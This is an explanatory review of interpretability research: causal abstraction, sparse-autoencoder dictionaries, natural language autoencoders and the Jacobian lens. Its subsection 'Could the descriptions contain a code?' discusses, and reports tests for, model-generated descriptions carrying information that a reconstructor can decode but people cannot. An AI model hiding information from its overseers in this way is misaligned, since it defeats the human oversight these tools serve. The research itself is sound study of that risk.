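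Causal abstraction is a theory of when a coarse model also gets interventions right. It compares two procedures. One is to intervene on the detailed system, let it run, and translate the result into coarse terms. The other is to translate first, make the corresponding intervention on the coarse model, and run that. If τ translates states and ω translates interventions, the coarse model is exact when, for every intervention i that it covers,

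τ(detailed system after i) = coarse model after ω(i)

For example, suppose a network adds three numbers, and researchers suspect that it adds the first two and then adds the third to their sum. They run it on 1, 2 and 3, and then on 4, 5 and 6, where the first two numbers add up to 9. They copy the activations that supposedly hold this 9 into the first run, replacing those for 1 + 2. If they are right, the network should now answer 12, which is 9 + 3. If all such swaps give the predicted answers, the two-step description is exact for these interventions, however many activations the network uses for each step.

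Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues argue in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) that the theory of causal abstraction can serve as the foundation of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the algorithms inside models. They say the goal is to find algorithms that people can understand and that are "faithful simplifications" of the low-level details. Faithfulness is a matter of degree, and according to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), work on large language models in practice aims for approximate causal abstraction, where the simplified and detailed procedures only need to give similar results.

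The theory's weak point is the translation. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues, who showed that researchers can map any algorithm onto any network if they may use any translation. A complicated enough translation can do the computation itself, which researchers then wrongly attribute to the network. So they have to limit themselves to simple translations, usually linear ones, without knowing whether these can capture how the model represents things.

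More than one explanation can also pass the test. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) cites earlier work showing that the same network can fit several high-level algorithms and that the same algorithm can fit several parts of a network.

### An activation in a hundred words

An activation of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits. A hundred words chosen freely from a vocabulary of 42,000 carry at most about 1,540 bits, roughly 1/43 as many. To give every possible activation its own text, each text would need nearly 4,300 words.

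Both figures are upper limits. Real paragraphs carry much less than 1,540 bits, because grammar and meaning make each word partly predictable from the others. The 65,536 bits are the space needed to store the state. The amount of information in it could be much less, because most of the possible combinations of 4,096 numbers probably never occur in a working model.

The text a model has read sets a much lower limit on the information an activation can contain. A language model computes its activations from that text and from its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has both can run the model again and get the same activation, apart from small rounding differences between computers. If the text is 100 tokens long and the model has 100,000 possible tokens, the text carries at most about 1,660 bits, so for a given model the activation can't contain more information than that.

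A lossless description of an activation can be very short. "The state of this model after reading this text" identifies it exactly but doesn't explain it. Someone who runs the model on the text will get 4,096 numbers they still can't interpret, because the model computes them using billions of weights that the person doesn't understand either.

Sun and Toneva's framework has a similar case. They define an interpretation as a coarser causal model of a circuit, the part of a network that performs a certain task. By this definition, each circuit is an interpretation of itself. They call this the trivial interpretation and admit it is "not very useful". At the other extreme, an interpretation can treat the whole network as a single box that turns inputs into outputs. This is the shortest possible interpretation, but it fits every network that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, whatever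 happens inside.

Sun and Toneva place interpretations between these extremes by measuring how much two implementations of the same interpretation can differ, which they call interpretive compression. It is zero if the interpretation specifies the circuit completely, and largest for the single box. A useful explanation has to be somewhere in between, but the measure doesn't determine where.

### What else an explanation needs

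Gauderis and colleagues try to determine which of the descriptions in between is best. They start from the idea that an explanation can be judged by two lengths. Its own length is its complexity, and the length of the corrections someone would need to get from it to what the model really does shows how unfaithful it is. They treat the choice as a rate-distortion problem rather than adding the two lengths. People first decide how faithful an explanation must be, and then look for the least complex one that is faithful enough.

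Faithfulness here requires an explanation detailed enough to reconstruct, within a tolerance, what each part it explains does. Matching the model's outputs isn't enough, and neither is a label like "a mathematical function", which is uninformative because it is true of every part.

Engineers divide a network into layers and neurons, but the steps of its computation may not follow those boundaries. Gauderis and colleagues therefore propose compressive refinement, which means rewriting a model in simpler parts without changing what it computes. In their example, a model identifies animals and their colours, and its original parts mix the two tasks. After refinement, one set of parts identifies the animal and another identifies the colour, and each set is much easier to explain.

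This could go wrong if the simpler parts are harder for people to interpret. Gauderis and colleagues distinguish how much it takes to describe the parts and their connections from how much it takes to relate the parts to concepts people have. A refinement improves the explanation only if it reduces the first amount by more than it increases the second. The first is a property of the model and is easier to measure than the second, which depends on the reader.

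Gauderis and colleagues expect the two quantities to fall together in many cases, because a model that performs well may rely on the same regularities that people use to think about the task. They call this a conjecture, and their proofs do not depend on it. They also acknowledge that standard measures of complexity assume a reader with unlimited computing power, which no person has. Neither their framework nor the information bottleneck accounts for the time a person needs to understand a short description, such as a one-line mathematical definition that can take a student a week to understand.

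### How much detail networks can spare

In principle, a network can be described exactly in fewer terms if much of its detail is redundant for the purpose at hand. Several studies from 2026 provide evidence about how much redundancy real networks have.

Mele, Castagna and colleagues (2026), in *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations*, asked which neurons of a small network someone could ignore. They recorded only whether each neuron's output was positive or negative, which gave a pattern of signs for every input. If an observer ignores some of the neurons, certain patterns become indistinguishable. Mele and colleagues then tried to reconstruct how often each full pattern occurs from the neurons that remained, by treating the patterns that had merged as equally common. The mapping entropy is the size of the error in this reconstruction:

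S = Σ p(φ) log [p(φ) / p̄(φ)]

Here φ is a full pattern, p(φ) is its actual frequency, and p̄(φ) is its reconstructed frequency. The best set of neurons to keep is the one with the lowest mapping entropy.

The researchers first tested this on networks whose structure they knew. A "teacher" network had two neurons, and a "student" network had ten, five copies of each teacher neuron. When the copies were exact, two student neurons were enough, and the method correctly picked one from each group. This is like merging A1 and A2 when both lead to B with probability 0.3. When the copies were slightly off, the method no longer picked a balanced pair, and it needed four neurons to represent both groups equally. In a larger network with 25 neurons, inexact copies raised the number needed from five to 15.

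Networks that had learned from the teacher, rather than being built as copies, also needed four and 15 neurons, even though they ended up very close to it. Exact redundancy therefore seems easy to lose. But mapping entropy may overstate the loss. It measures how well someone can reconstruct the patterns of neurons, and Mele and colleagues point out that it doesn't test whether the smaller network does the same job. It can also understate the loss, because it doesn't count merging two equally common patterns as a loss, even if the network responds to them in completely different ways.

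The method nevertheless did well in a practical test. Mele and colleagues trained a network with 30 hidden neurons to tell handwritten ones from sevens. When they kept only three to 12 neurons, those chosen by mapping entropy typically gave much more accurate results than random selections of the same size, but the advantage faded when they kept more. A network this size is tiny compared with a language model, and the study didn't compare the method with standard ways of choosing neurons, which use information about the task.

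Different networks can also share a coarse description. Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list, and two count. For each algorithm, they generated 100 networks with different weights and architectures. They compared the networks' activations using a score that is near 1 when the activations for two algorithms are indistinguishable and near 0 when they are easy to tell apart. Networks that ran the same algorithm had high scores. Different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 against one another, but only 0.01 against the counting algorithms.

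So "it sorts the list" describes something these networks have in common, even though their weights differ. But the researchers had built the algorithms in, and such a clear result is less likely for abilities a network has learned by itself. They found a similar pattern in trained language models on a simple task, completing sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within two families of models, and 0.13 between them.

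Large language models may already discard much of the detail in their input. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026), by Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, treats training as lossy compression and measures how much information a model's activations carry about the text it has read and the text that follows. Early in the training of OLMo2 7B, an open model with about seven billion weights, the activations carried more and more information about the following text. Then, for most of training, information about individual input tokens fell while information about the following text held up. A model with one billion weights completed the first phase but not the second.

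Across 47 open models, those with more information about the following text per bit of information about the input tended to do better on a set of benchmarks (r = 0.52). This moderate correlation doesn't show that compression causes good performance. Earlier researchers found that in some simpler networks the compression phase depends on design details, and that networks can generalise without it.

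These measurements also don't mean that the models have lost the details of the text they processed. Conklin and colleagues estimate information by softly sorting activations by direction, so those that point in similar directions count as nearly the same. Two texts can still produce different activations, and a small difference could matter later. The estimates cover only stretches of up to four tokens and depend on the sample of text. Conklin and colleagues present them as useful for comparing models rather than as measures of the true amount of information.

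If the compression account is broadly right, a description that preserves all of a model's predictions probably can't omit much detail, because training has already removed a lot of what was unnecessary. A description that only has to answer a narrower question can omit more. For example, someone who wants to know whether a model has recognised a text as French can ignore almost everything in its activations, including most of what the model needs to predict the next word.

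## What do dictionaries of model features capture, and what do they miss?

To tell whether a model has recognised a text as French, a researcher first has to find the part of the activation that represents this. It is unlikely to be a single number, because superposition spreads many features over the same numbers. Sparse autoencoders are the best-known tool for separating these features. Researchers use them to turn an activation into a short list of active features, then name each feature. Both steps can lose information, because the listed features may not add up to the activation and a name may not fit its feature.

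### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. An encoder compares the activation with every feature in the dictionary and gives each one a strength, which is zero for nearly all of them. A decoder then multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, the two steps are

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

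x̂ = c + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

Here x is the activation, fᵢ is the strength of feature i, and x̂ is the reconstruction. The autoencoder learns the encoder directions eᵢ, the decoder directions dᵢ and the offsets bᵢ and c. Nobody tells it which concepts to look for. Training adjusts these numbers to make the following as small as possible, averaged over a large sample of activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is a penalty on the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. It includes the length of each direction, ‖dᵢ‖, because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by pairing tiny strengths with long directions. The researchers choose λ, and a larger value gives a shorter list but a less accurate reconstruction.

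The sheet of colours from earlier works as a small dictionary, with three features (red, green and blue) in two dimensions. Suppose λ is 0.1. Full red plus full green gives the point (1/2, √3/2). The simple readout gives red and green a strength of 1/2 each, so the reconstruction gets only halfway to the point. The squared error is 0.25 and the penalty is 0.1, for a total of 0.35. An encoder that gives both colours their full strength has no error and a penalty of 0.2, for a total of 0.2. Adding a fourth feature, yellow, that points straight at the mixture lowers the total to 0.1, because yellow at strength 1 reconstructs the point on its own. Training can therefore favour a compound feature even when the activation is a sum of two separate ones.

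The penalty also makes features look weaker than they are. For pure red, the best strength is 0.95 rather than 1, because lowering it to 0.95 reduces the penalty by more than it increases the error. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* by dropping the penalty. Their encoder keeps the k strongest features for each activation and sets the rest to zero. The researchers fix k in advance.

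### The large dictionaries of 2024

A month after Anthropic published its dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4, using a layer five-sixths of the way through the model. Newer models have long since overtaken both Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

| Dictionary | Features | Inactive over 10 million tokens | Left in use |
|---|---|---|---|
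| Claude 3 Sonnet, small | 1 million | 2% | 1 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, medium | 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, large | 34 million | 65% | 12 million |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | 15 million |

The number of unused features depends heavily on the training method. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features went unused without preventive measures. They reduced this to 7% by starting the encoder and decoder with matching directions and by training unused features to account for the remaining error. So the 12 million features in use in the largest Claude dictionary don't show that the model has only that many concepts.

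There is direct evidence that Claude 3 Sonnet had more features than the dictionaries found. The model could list all the London boroughs when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. Among chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, a dictionary was much more likely to have a feature for a concept that came up often in text. A concept had a 50% chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of features in use. By this rule, finding a feature for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary with about a billion features in use.

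A dictionary can still convey a concept that has no feature of its own. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together pick out New York City.

### Why there is no fixed number of features

The smallest Claude dictionary has one feature for San Francisco, the medium one has two, and the largest has eleven narrower ones. Researchers call this feature splitting. All three dictionaries describe the same model, so the number of San Francisco features depends partly on the size of the dictionary.

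There might still be a right number of features, which a good enough dictionary would contain. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, looked for signs of a canonical set, which would be unique and complete and whose features could not be broken down further. They worked mostly with GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, and trained dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features for it.

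Researchers tested whether a dictionary was complete by copying features into it from a larger one. Features unlike any in the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstructions, which means it had been missing information. Features that closely resembled existing ones tended to make the reconstructions worse, because the same information was then counted twice. In a comparison of dictionaries with 768 and 1,536 features, 657 features in the larger one (43%) had no close counterpart in the smaller, including one that responds to the phrase "make sure".

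To find out whether features break down further, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. It rewrote 49,152 features as combinations of 2,304 simpler ones, using about four for each. The parts of the Albert Einstein feature included scientists, famous people, astronomy, "German" and words starting with a capital E. The researchers then tested whether a language model could pick the original feature from five options using only the labels of its parts. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

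Leask and colleagues explain these compounds with an example much like the yellow feature. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six features are enough to describe any coloured shape, but each description needs two of them. A larger dictionary can have a separate feature for each of the nine combinations, so a blue square needs only one. Since training rewards descriptions that use fewer features, larger dictionaries tend to learn the combinations.

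The evidence on compounds has limits. The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the feature directions, so the parts it found for Einstein don't fully account for the Einstein feature. Splitting a direction into parts also doesn't show that the model combines those parts when it represents him. The study covered two fairly small models and no dictionary close in size to the largest one for Claude. Even so, the evidence makes "34 million" a poor estimate of how many basic concepts a model has.

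General features can also develop gaps through what is called absorption. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words that start with S, which fails on "short" because a more specific feature for "short" has taken over part of its direction. Someone who used the general feature to find words starting with S would miss "short" and have no sign of the error.

Using the same method on the same data doesn't reliably produce the same dictionary. According to Barez and colleagues, two training runs that differ only in their random starting point often share fewer than half their features. Common features with a clear meaning tend to reappear, while rare ones vary a lot.

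Some of the extra features in a large dictionary are combinations, as if an English dictionary had an entry for "blue square" as well as for "blue" and "square". Others are concepts that smaller dictionaries missed. The size of a dictionary could therefore be higher or lower than the number of distinctions a model makes, and nobody knows by how much.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

The three Claude dictionaries each explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which leaves up to 35% unexplained. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) calls the unexplained part "dark matter".

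Variance explained doesn't measure how much the missing part of an activation matters to the model. A more direct test is to replace the activation with its reconstruction and run the rest of the model. When Gao and colleagues did this, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% as much computing power.

The same dictionary scores 98.2% on another common measure, which compares the harm from the reconstruction with the harm from setting the activation to zero. The scores differ so much because zeroing a whole layer's activation makes the model nearly useless, so even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. The 10% figure is more informative, and it suggests that the dictionary loses much of what separates GPT-4 from a considerably weaker model.

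Larger dictionaries have smaller errors, but the error may never reach zero. The formula that best fitted the results of Gao and colleagues implies that, however large the dictionary, about 20% of the variance would remain unexplained with 32 active features per token, and about 18% with 128. These figures are extrapolated far beyond any dictionary the team trained, so they are only a rough guide. The remaining error could be noise, or structure that a sum of a few features can't capture.

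A curve may be one such structure. Leask and colleagues mention earlier work in which GPT-2's activations for the names of weekdays, as reconstructed from a group of features, formed a cycle. Curves can be hard for a dictionary to capture. Suppose a model represents the time of day as a point on a circle, which can be described completely by its angle. If only one feature can be active at a time, four evenly spaced directions explain 82% of the variance and 24 explain 99.4%, but no finite number explains all of it. If two can be active at once, four directions are enough for a perfect reconstruction.

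Even the perfect reconstruction could mislead people. Someone reading the labels would see four separate features, perhaps "midnight", "morning", "noon" and "evening", and nothing to show that they belong to a single quantity that runs in a circle. The reconstruction error is zero, so it wouldn't reveal this loss.

Missing information also affects attempts to trace how a model reaches an answer. Researchers do this with attribution graphs, which show how features influenced one another and the output on a particular prompt. To draw one, they replace parts of the model with a dictionary trained to imitate what those parts compute. Barez and colleagues report that, in an 18-layer model, a full replacement had the same most likely next token as the original on only about half of prompts.

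Researchers can make the replacement match the original exactly on any one prompt by adding a correction at every layer and copying the original's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens. The corrections contain whatever the features missed, but don't explain it.

The missing part can also confuse experiments in which researchers change a feature to see what it does. If they replace an activation with an edited reconstruction, the model may behave differently because of the edit or because the unexplained part is gone. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, describe a way to avoid this. Researchers can leave the original activation in place and add only the change in the features:

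x′ = x + Σ (fᵢ′ − fᵢ) dᵢ

The unexplained part then stays the same. This makes the experiment cleaner, but the edited activation may still be one the model would never produce by itself.

### What a label leaves out

Even a perfect dictionary would contain only directions and strengths, not names. To name a feature, researchers usually look at the texts that activate it most strongly, which may not be typical of the texts that activate it. The Golden Gate Bridge feature responds most strongly almost entirely to references to the bridge, but it also responds more weakly to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the time the feature is active, it has nothing to do with the bridge, and that its name therefore gives people a false sense of security.

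Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that their labels fit strong activations well but fit worse as activations get weaker. They chose four features that were easy to interpret and had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the labels matched the text for about 1,000 activations of each. They are not too worried about the poorer fit, because the strongest activations affect the model's behaviour the most, and they expect very weak ones to mean little.

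They also tested the labels by changing the features. When they set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest recorded strength, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This is good evidence that the feature is related to the bridge, but weaker evidence of what it does at ordinary strengths, and almost no evidence about the weak activations that the critics have in mind.

Labels can be too broad as well as too narrow. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An automated scoring method gave a high score to a label that covered every use of "stop". Suppose a text contains the word 1,000 times, and 50 of those are in "don't stop" or "can't stop". The broad label covers all 50 places where the feature is active, but also 950 where it is not.

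Gao and colleagues warn that this problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and their features become more specific. Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations more accurately, but people may find their features harder to describe accurately in a few words.

Researchers can find a good label for a feature with enough work, but nobody could do that much work by hand for 12 million features. One feature in the smallest Claude dictionary was active when a variable in a Python program had the misspelt name "rihgt". It did not respond to the same typo in an English sentence, so it was not a feature for typos in general. It did respond to similar bugs in two other programming languages, and to dividing by zero. When the researchers turned the feature up, the model reported an error in correct code, and when they turned it far down, the model ignored a real one. The label "errors in code" fits all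 these results, although the researchers suspect that many other features represent other kinds of error.

A feature's label can be correct and still not show how the model is using the concept. Templeton and colleagues found features related to deception, but they caution against reading too much into this, since a model can represent lies without telling them. A feature labelled "deception" could be active because the input is a spy novel.

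Gao and colleagues also tried to measure both losses together in GPT-2 Small. They described each feature by the short token patterns that activate it, used these patterns to predict how strongly it would activate, and decoded those predictions. The model did better with these reconstructions than it would have using only pairs of neighbouring tokens. That is a low bar, but token patterns are also much cruder than English descriptions. The test is valuable because it measures how well a model performs when people keep only the part they can explain.

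Good scores for labels may not show that a dictionary has found something the model learned. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Heap and colleagues compared dictionaries for trained models with dictionaries for models with random weights. The two kinds of dictionary got similar overall interpretability scores in several settings. Some features may therefore reflect patterns already in the text rather than anything the model learned.

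### Detecting known concepts and discovering new ones

People who already know what they are looking for can use a probe, which is simpler than a dictionary. A probe is a small classifier trained to tell apart the activations from different sets of examples, such as French and non-French texts. It works on the original activations, so it avoids the dictionary's reconstruction error.

In an early test, Gao and colleagues looked for the single dictionary feature that best predicted the answer to each of 61 yes-or-no tasks. These features did better than the best single numbers in the activation. A probe is a much stronger baseline, though, because it can use all the numbers together.

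Later comparisons have been less favourable. One study of Gemma, a family of open models from Google, reported that classifiers using dictionary features did well, but it compared them with classifiers that used only the activation at the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) let the competing classifiers combine information from the whole text, and much of the features' apparent advantage may have come from the lack of such a baseline. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the studies differ in other ways too, so the baselines may not explain the whole disagreement.

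Dictionaries also did poorly when used to control a model's output. In the CLaS-Bench benchmark, researchers tried to make an open Llama model answer in a chosen language by changing its activations. Changing them directly scored 84.5 on a combined measure of correct language and relevance, while changing them through dictionary features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, which may explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

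Defenders of dictionaries reply that these are the wrong tests, because a probe can find only what someone has thought to look for, while a dictionary may reveal concepts that nobody expected. Peng and colleagues argued this in 2025, and the surveys from 2026 largely accept it. Barez and colleagues write that sparse autoencoders were designed for exploratory discovery, and that probes and similar methods are more direct when people already know the concept. They also note that better reconstruction and sparsity scores don't reliably improve results on practical tasks.

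This reply seems good, and it matters more for unfamiliar concepts than for French. To train a probe, someone has to sort examples by whether the concept applies, and people can't do that for a concept they don't have.

Dictionaries can help researchers discover features they hadn't specified in advance. In one small example, Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a sentence in which John says he wants to be alone, followed by "John feels", and switched off each active feature in turn. The two features that did most to make "sad" more likely than "happy" were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. This result is easy to believe because it matches how a person might reason about John, but a feature that matched no human idea would be much harder to check.

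Changing such a feature and watching the output may not show how the model normally uses it. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a 2024 case from Makelov and colleagues in which an edit changed the model's answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. The edited direction combined a part that tracked the concept but had no effect on the output with a part that could affect the output but was normally inactive. The edit connected the two, so it looked as if researchers had found how the model used the concept. Such a direction can be useful for controlling a model even though it gives researchers a wrong explanation of how the model works.

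Dictionaries may also work worst for discovering concepts that people have no words for. People probably have words for many of the concepts that come up often in text, so the missing ones are more likely to be rare. Rare concepts require the largest dictionaries, and their features are the least likely to reappear when researchers train the dictionary again.

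## How much of a model's internal state can be put into ordinary words?

A dictionary can only describe an activation in terms of the dictionary's own features, which someone still has to name. Two tools that researchers at Anthropic published in 2026 turn activations into words more directly. The natural language autoencoder generates a few paragraphs about an activation. The Jacobian lens lists the tokens that an activation makes the model more likely to output, immediately or later.

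The main figures for the two tools seem to conflict. The autoencoder's paragraphs are enough to recover 60–80% of the variance in a model's activations, but the directions that the lens links to words account for less than 10%.

### From activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built the autoencoder from two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of one of the tokens in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the activation from the description alone. The reconstructor uses the model's layers up to the one the activation came from.

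The verbalizer has never had an activation as input, so at first it writes nonsense. To give the training a warm start, the researchers take snippets of text, record the model's activation at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 list what a language model would probably use to predict the next words. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. Claude Opus 4.5 sees the text but not the activation, so its summaries are guesses about the model's state.

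In the second stage, which doesn't use the summaries, the verbalizer writes a description of an activation, and the reconstructor turns the description into a new activation. The error is the squared distance between the original and new activations, as in a sparse autoencoder. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce this error and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to small errors. A penalty limits how much the verbalizer's writing style changes. Nothing in this stage directly rewards a description for being true or easy to understand.

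Variance explained rises from about 0.3–0.4 after the warm start to 0.6–0.8 at the end of training, and each doubling of training steps adds roughly the same amount. The researchers first scale all activations to the same length, so these figures only measure how well the reconstructor recovers the activations' direction.

A reconstruction that explains 70% of the variance isn't very close to the original activation. Its squared error is 30% of the squared error from always guessing the average activation, so it is typically a little more than half as far from the original as that guess.

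Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, a summary for general readers, reports that the descriptions also become more informative during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this in five settings where they knew some of what the activation should contain. Scores improved for all three Claude models they studied, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification test, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. The researchers point out that a language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so the results don't show that the descriptions contain anything a reader of the text would miss.

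### Changing a rhyme by editing the description

A description could fit the text a model is reading but be unrelated to what the model does next. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model added a line ending in "rabbit". Earlier research on a smaller Claude model had found that it considers possible rhymes before it starts the second line. The autoencoder's description of the activation at the line break mentions a rabbit several times, which is consistent with that finding.

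The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor and took the difference between the two results as a direction for the edit, which they added to the model's real activation at the line break. This keeps whatever the reconstruction had missed, as do the edits to dictionary features that Lamsiyah and colleagues describe.

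The edit worked about half the time. When the researchers made it strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". Some of the other endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also replaced the whole activation with the edited reconstruction, but this did not change the rhyme in Claude Opus 4.6. It did change the rhyme in the smaller model, at a layer where earlier research had located the plan. They suggest that the plan in Opus 4.6 may matter more at another layer or be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction may be too inaccurate.

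The successful edits may have a simpler explanation. The edited description contains the word "mouse", so the edit may just make the model more likely to say "mouse", whatever it had planned. A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the instructions above the request contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, without adding any number to it, and the model gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random direction.

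This supports the idea that the descriptions can pick out things the model acts on. But the behaviour in the second experiment changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it with the public version of the model. In both experiments, they also had a good idea of what to look for.

### False details

The descriptions contain many false statements. To find out which parts people can trust, the researchers ran the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary texts. They had another model break the descriptions into claims and check each claim against the text.

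*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a 2026 study from the MATS research programme, reports that 64% of claims about a text's theme were right, compared with 28% of claims about people and other named things and 24% of claims about details. The false claims are usually related to the text. For example, one description of a passage about Korean historical records named a set of royal annals that the passage did not mention. Someone who remembers what an article was about might similarly fill in the details from general knowledge.

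Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions for nearby tokens. Deleting true claims also harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but this difference was reliable only on average, so it is a poor way to check any single claim. The researchers recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes instead of trusting individual statements.

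These checks cover only claims about the text. Claims about what the model believes or plans can't be checked this way, and they could be wrong more or less often. Even correct claims may not come directly from the activation, because the verbalizer is a full language model and could infer something likely from what the activation contains, then describe it as if the activation contained that too.

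The descriptions are also long. Describing every token of a 1,000-token answer at a single layer would produce about 500,000 tokens of text, so users of the tool have to describe only a few tokens or have another model summarise the output.

### Could the descriptions contain a code?

The reconstructor is also a language model, and it trains together with the verbalizer, so the descriptions could come to contain information that the reconstructor can decode but people can't. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions turned into garbled text while variance explained kept rising.

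Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their paragraphs and translating them into French. If the code depended on exact wording or order, these changes should have ruined the reconstruction. The changes caused only small drops in variance explained, and the drops did not grow during training.

Summarising the description in two or three sentences did much more harm, and so did making it more coherent, which removed contradictory claims. The researchers say they expected this, because both changes remove information. But if removing contradictions makes the reconstruction much worse, the reconstructor may be using information from statements that can't all be true.

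A code can also depend on which claims the verbalizer makes rather than how it words them. Suppose the verbalizer always wrote about goats when the model was reading about ships. The reconstructor could learn this rule, and its reconstruction would be just as accurate if someone translated "goats" into French, but the text would mislead people.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* comes close to testing this by training two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly old open model with about seven billion weights. The first had a normal warm start. For the second, the researchers asked the model that writes the summaries to make every statement false. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged whether the claims in the resulting descriptions were true of the text.

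| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained after full training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims after full training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders ended up explaining almost the same amount of variance, although nearly everything the second one wrote was false. The normal one also became less truthful as its reconstructions improved, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant for the Claude models.

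One possible explanation is that the false claims vary with the text in a way the reconstructor can learn, as in the goat example. Another is that the false descriptions were partly true, since they usually quoted the end of the text correctly, as did descriptions from the finished autoencoder. When the researchers trained a third autoencoder using only the paragraph about the last token, it explained 67% of the variance, so much of the variance may depend on which token the model has just read and what is likely to follow it.

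The same study suggests that training quickly removes statements that don't help the reconstruction. The researchers added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary in a warm start, and the verbalizer learned to repeat it. The sentence disappeared after fewer than 100 of about 780 steps in the second stage. A false statement can still survive if the reconstructor can use it.

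These results come from one small model and a small set of training texts, and the descriptions were much shorter than Anthropic's. Descriptions from the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 contain far more true claims, even though it explains less of the variance (0.61). But this also supports the study's main point that variance explained is poor evidence that a description is true.

*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, a post by another outside researcher, claims that a different reward solves the problem of false claims. The full paper is still in preparation.

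### A direction for every token

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens to find which concepts a model is ready to put into words, even if it never does. The lens doesn't write descriptions, so it can't invent details the way a method that writes them can.

The lens measures how the model's output would change if an activation changed slightly. Suppose that raising one number in the activation by 0.1 raises the score for the token "spider" by 0.3 in one text and by 0.1 in another, and lowers it by 0.1 in a third. The average effect is a rise of 0.1. The lens averages such effects over 1,000 texts, and over the current token and all later ones. A change that makes the model output "spider" only in one unusual sentence has little influence on the average.

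For each layer, the researchers collect these effects in a matrix called the average Jacobian:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is the activation at that layer and h_final is an activation at or near the end of the model, for the same token or a later one. To read an activation, they calculate

scores = W · norm(J h)

W is the model's own matrix for turning its final activation into a score for each token, and "norm" is the rescaling the model applies just before. The result is a ranked list of tokens. Each row of WJ gives one token's direction in the activation space.

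The lists often contain words that are in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at the top of the list in successively later layers. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" topped the list.

To measure how much of an activation these directions account for, Gurnee and colleagues approximated it as a sum of a few of them. They kept adding directions until the next one improved the approximation no more than a random direction would. In the model's middle layers, they typically needed about 25. Together, these explained at most 10 percentage points more of the variance than the same number of random directions would. The researchers call this word-linked part of the activation its J-space component.

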